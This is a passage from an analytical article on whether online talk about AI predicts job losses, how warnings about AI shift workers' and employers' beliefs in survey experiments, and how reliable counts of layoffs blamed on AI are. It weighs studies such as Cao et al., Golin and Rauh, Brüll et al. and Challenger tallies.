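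A change in tone over time can also reflect who is posting rather than a change in opinion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in the two months after its launch. The discussion became more critical, mainly because sceptics joined it later. Early users had not changed their minds. For example, if 70% of the first 1,000 people to comment are positive and 40% of the next 1,000 are, the overall positive share falls from 70% to 55% even though nobody has changed their opinion.

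Users in programming and mathematical occupations tended to join the discussion early and were more positive, while those whose jobs centred on writing tended to join later and were more sceptical. This fits Ton's finding about mathematical professions and how the economic stakes looked at the time, when ChatGPT could write passable articles but for programmers was mostly an aid. By 2026 programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, so the same analysis might give a different result today.

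### Can online talk predict the job market?

Workers may notice changes before statisticians do. A copywriter whose clients have started using ChatGPT can complain about it on Reddit that evening, but official figures might take months to show a decline in copywriting, if they show it at all. If enough workers did this, their posts could serve as an early warning.

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) claim in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* that online discussion of language models predicts changes in employment one to seven months ahead. They counted Reddit posts and news articles about people using language models each month, sorted by occupation. For each of 13 occupational groups, they compared these counts with job postings on Indeed and with data from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles on net hiring, how long people stayed in jobs and how long they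 went without one.

The main tool is a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. Let y be the outcome, such as postings for designers, and d the amount of discussion. The test fits two equations, here with a lag of two months:

- Without discussion: y(t) = a + b₁·y(t−1) + b₂·y(t−2) + error
- With discussion: y(t) = a + b₁·y(t−1) + b₂·y(t−2) + c₁·d(t−1) + c₂·d(t−2) + error

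If the second equation's errors are smaller by more than chance is likely to explain, statisticians say that discussion "Granger-causes" postings. The name is misleading because the test is about prediction, not causation. For example, sales of Christmas cards help predict how much turkey people will buy a few weeks later, but they don't cause people to buy it.

The results vary by occupation. The Reddit signal mostly preceded net hiring by one to three months in fields such as business, management and the arts. It preceded job postings by one month in healthcare, five in computing and seven in the arts. Cao and colleagues also tested whether discussion improved forecasts. They trained the equations on ten months of data and predicted one or three months ahead. Forecasts improved in several fields, more often with Reddit than with news.

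The study's main weakness is its short time span. The formal analysis runs from June 2022 to June 2024, which gives 25 monthly observations per occupation. A standard Granger test with a seven-month lag can use only 18 of them, because the first seven lack a full seven months of earlier data. The test's second equation has 15 numbers to estimate (seven for past outcomes, seven for past discussion and a constant). With only three more observations than that, it can fit almost any data closely. The one-month lag is much safer, with 24 observations and three numbers to estimate.

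The number of tests is also a problem. Thirteen occupations, four outcomes, two sources and seven lags make 728 combinations. If discussion had no connection with jobs, about 36 of them would still pass at the 5% level and about seven at the 1% level. Cao and colleagues describe several dozen significant results, and their chart for job postings uses the stricter level, so chance probably does not explain all of them. But the pattern of lags is hard to interpret, and they describe it inconsistently, giving a delay for education postings of about seven months in one place and one month in another.

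The most likely alternative explanation is interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised them from March 2022 to July 2023. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and usually reduce hiring after a delay. Postings in all 13 groups fell from mid-2022, most sharply in computing, where companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Discussion of language models increased sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in the middle of this decline, so almost any subject that became popular that winter could appear to predict fewer vacancies later in 2023.

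Cao and colleagues start their analysis in June 2022 to avoid a sudden break in the postings data that month, which they attribute to the Fed and to technology companies' cuts. This removes the break, but the period they study still includes more than a year of further rate rises, and their equations don't include interest rates. An outcome's own past values capture some of the effect of rates, but they miss the effects of new rises and those that arrive after a longer delay.

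The timing also fits poorly with the early-warning theory. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that if language models were the main cause of worsening conditions in exposed occupations, the sharpest decline should have followed their mass release, but conditions were already worsening before it. Posts surged from December 2022, so they could not have warned of a decline that had already begun.

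Even if the signal is real, it may reflect adoption rather than fear. The discussion data are accounts of people using language models for their work, so they measure adoption, or at least talk about it. Designers could plausibly have described using an image generator in spring, and their employers could have changed their hiring in the autumn. Reddit would then be a rough gauge of observed exposure, but it would not follow that a wave of anxious posts, or an essay with 85 million views, predicts job losses. A Granger result can also show that discussion helps predict next month's hiring without showing whether more discussion means less hiring or more.

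A stricter test is now possible because more than two years of data have accumulated since the study's window closed, and interest rates have not followed the same path as in 2022 and 2023. Researchers could use the equations as they stood in June 2024 to forecast which occupations would grow or shrink, and after how many months, then compare those forecasts with what happened. If Reddit discussion still improved the forecasts once the equations included interest rates, the case for watching Reddit would be much stronger.

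## What warnings change: beliefs, career plans and employers' decisions

To test whether warnings change beliefs and behaviour, researchers run information experiments, in which they randomly choose who sees a warning. View counts can't show whether Matt Shumer's essay changed readers' minds or led them to save more money or hire fewer people. A poll showing more worry among heavy social media users wouldn't show this either, because worried people may seek out alarming posts.

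### How an information experiment works

In the experiment, researchers first ask respondents a question, such as what share of jobs they expect AI to replace, and record the answer as the prior belief. They then randomly assign each respondent to a group that reads a fact or a forecast, or to a control group that reads something unrelated or nothing. Everyone answers the question again, which gives the posterior belief. Because the groups differ only by chance before the message, a clear difference afterwards can be attributed to the message.

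Most people move part of the way towards a new figure:

posterior = (1 − λ) × prior + λ × new figure

Here λ is the learning rate, which is 0 for someone who ignores the figure and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. If a worker expects AI to replace 20% of jobs and then reads that it could replace 47%, a learning rate of one third raises the worker's estimate to 29%.

Researchers can also estimate how much beliefs change plans. If a message raises a belief by 10 points and the share of employers planning to train staff by 5 points, the estimate is that each one-point rise in the belief raises that share by half a point. This works only if the message affects plans through that belief alone. A gloomy video might also make viewers pessimistic about the whole economy, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute the effect of that pessimism to the belief being studied.

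Several of the studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. With an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. With an effect of 0.5, the figure is about 69%.

### Dates, reassurance and percentages

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether a nearer date makes a warning more alarming. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI and robots to be able to replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025),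 the forecasts had little effect on when people expected job losses or on their support for retraining and a basic income. Taken together, the three dated groups were modestly more worried about technological unemployment than the control group.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The difference between forecasts may also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and an effect had to exceed roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. The 2026 and 2030 forecasts could have had nearly as large an effect as the 2060 forecast and just missed that threshold.

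The university's headline also overstates the result, because Menon and Zhang measured how much a forecast added to people's worry, not how many people worry.

Reassurance had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected them to lower it. One group then read that new technologies create jobs as well as destroy them, and that a study of several countries had found no net job loss from robots. Their concern about national unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations and had not returned to its earlier level in a follow-up survey.

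A second group read that robots had reduced the share of low-skilled workers in employment. This message had little effect, probably because about 90% of respondents already expected technology to hurt some workers more than others.

The effect of the reassuring message also depended on people's prior beliefs. Pessimists about technology became less worried about national unemployment but kept their views on policy. Optimists became less worried about their own jobs and about inequality, and their support for government intervention fell. Among people in between, support for intervention rose slightly. An average over all respondents would hide most of these differences, because the changes in policy views partly cancel out.

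In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) compared how workers responded to two alarming figures. In May and June 2024 they collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in office, technical or creative jobs in the US and Japan. One group read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another read the same sentence with 47% instead.

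Both figures lacked some of their original qualifications. The 14% is the lowest of several estimates by Goldman Sachs economists of the share of work exposed to AI. The 47% is Frey and Osborne's, which predates generative AI. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents would interpret "exposed" in different ways, and they acknowledge that the word may sound more negative. They gave no source or time frame. This would be misleading in a forecast, but it is a realistic test of how people respond to such numbers, since headlines often leave out the same details.

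Respondents in both countries revised their expectations towards the figure they had read but drew different conclusions. Japanese workers who came to expect more replacement also expected higher inflation, driven by more investment, and were more willing to use generative AI at work. American workers expected weaker demand for labour in the short term and a fall in the skills their own jobs would require. The effect on expected labour demand was stronger among the more educated. Americans did not become more willing to use or learn the technology. Aoki and colleagues suggest that each country's history with robots may have influenced these reactions, because researchers found that robots replaced workers in the US but raised employment in the Japanese industries that used them.

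### Why some messages work and others don't

Part of the explanation is that a message changes a belief by λ × (new figure − prior), so it has no effect if people already believe it or don't trust it at all. The message about low-skilled workers matched what 90% of people already thought. The claim that there had been no net job loss contradicted what most people thought, so it could change beliefs more. The forecast for 2026 may have failed because people didn't trust it.

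The effect of a message also depends on how large a group it describes. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) cites an experiment in which general information about the economy changed what people expected for workers overall but not for their own occupations. This is consistent with the gap in polls between people's expectations for the country and for themselves.

People may also give the answers they think researchers want. After reading a paragraph about robots, a respondent can guess the purpose of the next question. This would inflate effects on beliefs more than effects on real decisions, which most of these experiments did not record.

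Reading a survey message is also very different from scrolling through social media for months. Respondents get paid to read one text from a stranger carefully, once. A social media user may see hundreds of posts, most for a few seconds, and some from friends or colleagues who have just lost their jobs.

A survey experiment can find that a warning has a small effect even if months of posts have had a large one, because the control group has seen those posts too. Suppose a person's belief starts 30 points below what the warnings claim, and each warning closes 10% of the remaining gap. The first warning raises the belief by 3 points. After ten warnings the gap is about 10 points, so the eleventh raises the belief by only about 1. An experiment that delivered the eleventh warning would find almost no effect, although the first ten had closed about two thirds of the gap.

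Repetition could also have less effect than this, since ten posts repeating one forecast contain little more information than one. None of these experiments altered people's feeds over several weeks, so they can't show how the effects add up.

### Taxes, unions and votes

Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of respondents put the chance above half. Workers who saw no risk preferred an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs preferred a rate of about a third. More fearful workers were also more likely to hold populist attitudes and to plan to join a union, retrain or change occupation.

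Those are correlations, and fear may not be the cause. Golin and Rauh give the example of workers who learn new skills slowly, which may lead them both to fear automation and to want a larger welfare state.

To separate the two, Golin and Rauh showed randomly chosen workers an estimate of the risk in their own occupation next to the figure the worker had just given. The estimate was worse than some workers had expected and better than others had. It was the average guess of workers in similar jobs in a May 2020 survey. One group read that it came from workers like themselves, and another that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, who had analysed that survey. The version credited to fellow workers had a slightly larger effect on views about redistribution.

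Workers who got bad news wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income, and were more likely to say they would join a union. They also placed themselves further to the left and were less likely to say they would vote. Good news made people more inclined to vote and more trusting of politicians. If real warnings work the same way, some of the people who come to want more redistribution will be less likely to vote.

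Golin and Rauh report the largest effects among workers whose estimate was 50 to 100 points below the figure they saw. These workers' preferred tax rate rose by 4 points, and the basic income they wanted more than doubled. Gaps that wide must have been rare. Even in food service and transport, among the most fearful occupations in the main survey, the average perceived risk was only about 50%, so a worker there would have had to start near zero to have such a gap.

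The 4-point effect is about what the correlation predicts if workers only partly accept new figures. The preferred tax rates of the least and the most fearful workers are at least 18 points apart. But if a worker closed a third of a 60-point gap between their perceived risk and the new figure, their perceived risk would rise by only 20 points, and the correlation would predict a rise in the preferred tax rate of about 4 points. So the link between fear and taxes may be mostly causal. Fear is also linked to retraining, but the bad news did not make workers more willing to retrain or to switch occupation.

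Support for policies addressing job loss often stays the same when people read about somebody else's job. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022. All read about a manufacturer introducing new computer-based technology. One group saw a news story about the downsides, in which an employee warned that up to 150 people would lose their jobs. Another read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. The largest group saw four tables with exact, randomly varied figures for jobs, wages and prices.

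On a scale from 1 to 5, the group that read only about costs rated the fairness of the company's decision 3.23. The group that read a vague description of costs and gains rated it 3.68, and the group that saw tables with exact figures rated it 3.37. Magistro and colleagues think people who saw no numbers imagined a better trade-off than the one in the tables. On average, the tables combined a 21% price cut with a net loss of 33 jobs and a 25% pay cut for the remaining low-skilled workers.

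Prices affected fairness ratings more than anything else in the tables. The average rating was 3.52 when prices halved and 3.19 when they did not change. Posts about layoffs usually leave out prices, partly because nobody knows yet whether customers will pay less. They therefore resemble the news story, the version that people judged most harshly.

The three groups did not differ in their support for eight policies, from retraining to taxes on automation, and retraining was the most popular in all three. Magistro and colleagues note that several earlier experiments also found no average effect on policy views. Golin and Rauh's result may differ because their respondents read about the risk in their own line of work, while most of the other experiments described one imaginary firm. Magistro and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so their experiment can't show whether the costs-only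 story made people less favourable than they would have been without it.

### Leaving a career early

Some people act on the fear. On 6 November 2026 the Guardian described American office workers who had left established careers because they expected AI to hollow them out. According to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, they included a software engineer who joined the police, a publicist who went back to university and an advertising producer who turned to acting and now works as a barista. Nobody had laid off the engineer or told him his job was at risk. He said AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding, and corporate work no longer felt secure.

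In *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, Yoder (2026) reports on people in the US who are leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades. The Globe and Mail had published similar Canadian stories ten days earlier. A graphic designer became a personal trainer in 2023, and a marketing specialist left to start a window and glass door repair business. He now uses an AI coding tool to run much of the firm's administration.

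These cases show that fear of AI can contribute to a major decision, but the Guardian warned that they were individual stories, not evidence of an exodus. American workers leave jobs more than five million times a month, so tens of thousands of such departures would not be noticeable in the total. Reporters also look for people who left, and rarely write about those who considered leaving but stayed.

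A story also cannot show what the person would have done without AI. The publicist also described burnout, and she chose a degree in comparative literature, which offers little protection from software that can write. People often have several reasons for leaving a job, and by late 2026 AI had become an easy one to give. Someone who left because of AI might instead blame a bad manager, and that case would not make the news.

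Surveys of intentions cover more people but are weaker evidence of actual career changes. SmarterArticles cites a poll of more than 3,000 North American professionals by the job site FlexJobs, in which over 60% said they would consider moving to a skilled trade for greater stability. Considering a move is easier than making one, since an electrician's apprenticeship takes years and usually means a pay cut at first. The poll did not ask how many respondents had applied for an apprenticeship.

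Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests that fear alone rarely makes people change course, but a German experiment by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner did find an effect on training. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports that employees in that experiment became more willing to take further training after learning how much of their occupation a machine could do, by about five percentage points in highly automatable occupations. The results may differ because of what people were told. Workers who read that machines can do 60% of their tasks may think of getting better at the other 40%, while those who read that they have a 60% chance of losing the job may see no point in training for it and look for protection instead, for example from a union.

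Enrolment records would be better evidence than stories or intentions. If fear were pushing large numbers of people out of office careers, trade schools and nursing courses should be admitting more former programmers and designers than in 2022, and more than the overall change in applications would predict. Researchers would still have to separate people who feared losing a job from people who couldn't find one.

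### Tax offices in Germany

An employer's beliefs can affect more people than a worker's fear, including everyone who might have applied for a job. Brüll and colleagues tested this on German tax advisers, whose firms do a lot of routine paperwork. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they wrote to more than 80,000 addresses on the profession's official register, and had 1,736 usable responses after cleaning the data. The typical firm had nine employees.

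The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a machine could already do. Randomly chosen groups then saw their answers next to figures from the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Brüll and colleagues emphasise that employers underestimated these figures. For clerks, 99.3% did, but overestimating was impossible because the official figure was 100%.

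Advisers who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 13.1 points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.3 for auditors and 9.1 for their own occupation. The table shows how an average change in belief affected the firms' plans.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the change in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dismissals, share of staff over three years | 23.1% | No clear effect |
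| Expected hiring, share of staff over three years | 13.6% | No clear effect |
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Plans to train staff | 76% | +5 |
| Plans to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 |

The employers expected AI to bring in more money and planned to keep most of it, but they did not plan to cut jobs. Some commented that they still hired clerks for work that software could do because clients want to talk to a person, and some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox.

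Brüll and colleagues also checked whether the firms advertised vacancies between April and August 2025, which is valuable because it records what employers did. They found no effect and conclude that the data exclude even moderate ones, which seems too strong. Only 1.3% of firms would have posted a vacancy anyway, and the plausible effects range from a fall of 0.19 percentage points, a seventh of that baseline, to a rise of 0.50 points, more than a third of it. The result rules out a collapse in advertising but not a noticeable decline.

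A warning about AI is also unlikely to lead to job losses in German tax advice. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that needed fewer clerks could leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off. The law reserves some filings for licensed advisers and fixes many of the fees, so a more productive firm earns more by taking on more clients. Advertising agencies and software companies have none of these protections.

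### Managers in Britain and America

Managers in a wider range of industries did react to a warning. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people who supervised staff, half in the US and half in the UK, in November 2025. Each watched one of three videos of about two minutes. The first summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, the second evidence that it could displace workers, and the third, for the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

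The productivity video had no effect on average. More than 70% of the managers already thought well of AI, so most learned nothing new from it, but it did make managers whose teams rarely used AI keener to promote it. The displacement video made managers less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Their planned staff numbers for the next year were also 0.2 standard deviations lower, which put about 58% of them below the control group's average.

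These managers wanted to buy less AI and employ fewer people, although a manager who believes that AI can replace workers might be expected to buy more of it. Merritt and colleagues read this as a preference for keeping things as they are, and the cut in staffing plans was largest among managers who had expected to hire. A manager who finds the future harder to predict may postpone every commitment, including software contracts and new hires.

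There are reasons for caution about the staffing result, which came mostly from the American managers. Among the British managers, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant, though the gap between the countries shrank once Merritt and colleagues adjusted for differences between the managers. Changes in what managers believed about AI's benefits and risks explained the drop in enthusiasm for AI but not the drop in staffing plans. The video may have lowered staffing plans in some other way, perhaps by making viewers expect a recession. The managers also answered minutes after watching, and nobody checked whether they hired fewer people in 2026.

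The German and the Anglo-American results don't necessarily conflict. The tax advisers were shown the percentage of tasks that could be automated, while the managers watched a film about lost jobs. Most of the tax advisers were self-employed and would keep the extra profit from automation, but a middle manager gains much less from automating a team and may lose the team. German tax firms were also short of staff. Any of these differences could explain why only the managers planned for fewer people, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which one does.

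### Hiring less before AI does the work

Employers can act on a forecast long before they have software that does the job, because hiring is an investment. Suppose a firm spends €20,000 to recruit and train a junior accountant, who then brings in €8,000 a year more than their salary. Over four years that comes to €32,000, a gain of €12,000. But if the manager thinks AI may take over the work after two years, the junior might bring in only €16,000. If the manager puts the chance of this at 50%, the expected return is €24,000 and hiring still pays. If the chance is above 75%, the expected return is less than the €20,000 spent, and the manager leaves the post empty.

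In this example, the vacancy disappears because the manager raised their estimate, perhaps after reading a viral essay, even though the software hasn't changed. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the firm can hire somebody in 2028, but the graduate who needed the job in 2026 has lost two years of experience. A junior is more exposed to this than an experienced accountant, who needs little training and so pays back the cost of hiring sooner.

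Forecasts about AI affect dismissals less than hiring. A firm has already paid to train its current staff, and they are still doing useful work, so it has no reason to dismiss them until software can replace them. Employers who act early on their beliefs should therefore mainly reduce hiring, and data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI do show slower hiring. But the same slowdown would appear if AI were already doing the work or if high interest rates were holding back hiring.

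Executives expect AI to have a small effect on headcount at their firms. SmarterArticles cites a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce their headcount by 0.7%.

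A 0.7% cut in jobs can still be large for people trying to get hired. A firm with 1,000 employees would lose seven jobs. If it normally hired 50 beginners a year and made the whole cut by hiring fewer of them, it would hire 43, or 14% fewer. Executives may also leave out of their answers any hires they postponed because they were unsure, since no one had been replaced.

Vacancies should return if employers cut them because of a belief about AI that later fades, but not if software now does the work. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that cut junior hiring and then adopted AI with firms that made equal cuts but never adopted it. If hiring later recovered only in the second group, that would suggest those firms had been reacting to forecasts.

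## Layoffs blamed on AI

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. But when a sociologist asked workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be nearly 5 million people. Both figures rely on employers' or workers' own accounts of why a job ended, and either group can be wrong.

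### What goes into the count

The best-known tally is Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly count of announced job cuts. If a bank announces 1,000 cuts and cites AI as the reason, all 1,000 go into that month's AI total. The tally doesn't show what software, if any, will do the work, or whether the bank actually dismisses 1,000 people.

Employers blamed AI for almost 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the 2026 figure had passed 142,000 by the end of November.

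| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Between the first two rows, the number of cuts blamed on AI rose 2.6-fold, while AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled. The share rose faster because employers announced half as many cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld reports that government cuts alone fell by 92%, to 23,794, which implies close to 300,000 a year earlier. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11%.

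Challenger's running total of layoffs blamed on AI since 2023 was 214,218 at the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网. Through October, it was about 193,000, some 15,000 below Goldman's figure for nearly the same period. The similar totals suggest that the counting is sound, but they don't show that AI caused the layoffs, because both rely on what companies announce.

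Monthly AI-attributed cuts also rose steeply over the period covered by the 5,000 average. Challenger recorded about 17,000 in 2023 and 2024 together, and an average of about 13,000 a month in 2026.

### Beside 1.7 million layoffs a month

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers each month, estimates that they laid off or discharged between 1.5 and 1.9 million people in most months from 2023 to 2025. If 1.7 million is typical, Goldman's 5,000 a month is 0.3% of the total. Even the record 38,579 cuts announced in May 2026 would be only 2.3%, assuming they all took place that month.

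This doesn't mean that AI causes 0.3% of layoffs. In 2026 Challenger recorded about 63,000 announced cuts a month for all reasons, roughly 4% of the official number. The other 96% include the end of seasonal jobs, dismissals for poor work and many layoffs at firms too small to issue a press release. Hardly any of those employers give a public reason.

AI's 21% share of announced cuts may not apply to the rest, because the companies that announce cuts are not typical employers. Technology firms made 26% of the cuts announced in 2026, and they have more use for AI than restaurants and building contractors, where many of the unannounced layoffs occur. If the 21% share did apply, AI would be causing about 350,000 layoffs a month.

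### One company's plan for 2030

A few large announcements can greatly change the monthly total of job cuts blamed on AI. In November, consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts, compared with 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. The company's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce probably accounts for most of both increases. The plan relies on automation, so it may also account for most of the 20,992 cuts blamed on AI that month.

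If the plan covers 15,000 jobs and they disappear at an even pace until 2030, the company will lose about 300 a month. Challenger's November figure would count all 15,000 at once. Many of these people work in manufacturing and distribution, so some may be replaced by robots and conveyor systems that have little connection to the chatbots most posts and polls are about.

Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on Challenger's records and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. One of them, Allstate, is cutting staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Challenger's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, told reporters that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were linking it to long-term plans for how they work.

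### Why the count may be too high

AI washing means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, the management professor Peter Cappelli calls some of these layoff announcements spin for investors. He argues that language models can replace single tasks but not whole roles, and that redesigning work around the models is slow, messy and often expensive. Zhao, who was also interviewed, says executives are under pressure to show value from their AI spending.

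Investors sometimes reward announcements that blame layoffs on AI. Block's shares, for example, jumped after Jack Dorsey announced its layoffs. But investors often welcome any cost cuts, so the rise doesn't show that mentioning AI made a difference. Dorsey may also have meant what he said, even if he had a motive to exaggerate AI's role.

The monthly swings are better evidence that the count partly reflects how companies choose to explain their cuts. Between May and October 2026, cuts blamed on AI fell by 97%, while cuts for all other reasons fell by 27%. AI tools did not get worse over the summer, and a steady replacement of workers by software would probably have produced more than the 1,265 cuts blamed on AI in October. Part of the swing must come from the timing of a few large reorganisations.

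One way to judge a layoff announcement is by whether it names the work that AI will take over. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast advise employers to name that work. For example, customers and former staff can check an insurer's statement that software now reads its claims forms, but not a statement that it is "reorganising for the AI era".

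Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work. Suppose a software company needs $30 million a year for computing power and finds it by closing a product team of 200 people who cost $150,000 each. The company could truthfully blame AI for the layoffs, even though no program had taken over the team's tasks. Zhao thinks many current layoffs are of this kind. Andy Challenger said similarly in April 2026 that money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

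When a company cuts jobs to fund spending on AI, the layoffs are attributed to AI but are not displacement. If that spending falls, the company can afford to hire again.

### Why it may be too low

An employer that cuts jobs because of AI has good reasons not to say so. Blaming AI can frighten the remaining staff, draw attention from politicians and annoy customers. "Restructuring" and "market conditions" are safer explanations and often partly true. By the end of October, employers had blamed market and economic conditions for 130,531 of the cuts announced in 2026, about 9,000 more than they blamed on AI. Some of those cuts may have both causes. For example, a travel agency may truthfully blame falling bookings when it dismisses ten clerks, then use a chatbot instead of rehiring when bookings recover.

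Like the official payroll count, the tallies also miss freelancers, because a client who stops using one has no layoff to announce. A retailer that lets its contract with an outside call centre expire has none to announce either. The call-centre company may then dismiss people, but it would probably blame the lost contract. Freelance writing and customer support are among the kinds of work where AI could most easily replace people, so the tallies could miss many people who lose work to it.

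Goldman's tally of 208,000 also leaves out jobs that disappear through hiring freezes or because people who leave aren't replaced, as Lichtenberg points out. In June 2026, Goldman's economists used a separate model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. This is similar to the number of AI-attributed cuts announced per month in 2026, but the model estimates a net change and includes jobs that employers never filled, while the tally counts gross cuts and misses most employers.

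### What employers told New York

New York State requires larger employers to file a notice before a mass layoff. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from these notices, and the form now has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, no business reported AI as a reason in the first year.

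HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed layoff notices by February 2026, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools. The National Law Review suggests that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and businesses aren't reporting it.

The result is weaker evidence for the first explanation than it looks. If AI had contributed to the layoffs at 1% of these companies and all of them had filled in the form honestly, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box is 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20%, so the result could easily be luck. At 5% of companies, the chance would be less than one in 3,000. If employers answered truthfully, the result is good evidence that AI did not play a part at as many as 5% of the companies, but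 it can't rule out a handful of cases. The timing also matters, because about two thirds of all AI-attributed cuts have come since the start of 2026, and most of that year's cuts came after the checkbox's first year had ended.

Amazon shows how hard it is to tell whether a company that leaves the form's AI box unticked is being honest. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. That October, after Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts, he told investors that the cuts were driven by the company's culture and not really by AI, at least for the moment. An unticked box is consistent with his second statement, but anyone who remembered the first could reasonably suspect that AI had influenced the decision. A form cannot establish a manager's actual reasons.

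Employers also have different incentives depending on the audience. On an earnings call, crediting AI can make a layoff look like progress. On a state form, ticking the box offers no reward and may bring questions from unions, journalists and legislators. The 208,000 announced cuts could therefore overstate AI's role, while the zero in New York could understate it.

Newsweek counted three states with disclosure rules of this kind by December 2026. One is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on 30 September that requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. "Causes" may be a stricter test than New York's "contributed to", since an employer can accept that AI played a part without accepting that it was the cause.

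A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would go further by requiring private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices. The New York State Senate describes it as the first of its kind in the country. In August 2026, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. Because the reports wouldn't be limited to mass layoffs, they could include smaller changes that neither Challenger nor the state form records.

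### What workers say

Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, asked workers instead of employers. He commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. One of the 25 questions was whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that about 3% said yes, about 95% said no and the rest were not sure. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people had lost a job to AI.

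However, the number is much larger than the one in employers' announcements. Three percent of the roughly 160 million US workers is about 4.8 million, or about 23 times Goldman's 208,000.

Sampling error explains very little of this gap. In a sample of 1,250, 3% is about 38 people, and the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the plausible range is 2% to 4% of workers, or about 3 to 6 million people. If the true number were 208,000, only 0.13% of workers would have lost a job to AI, and the sample should have included only one or two of them.

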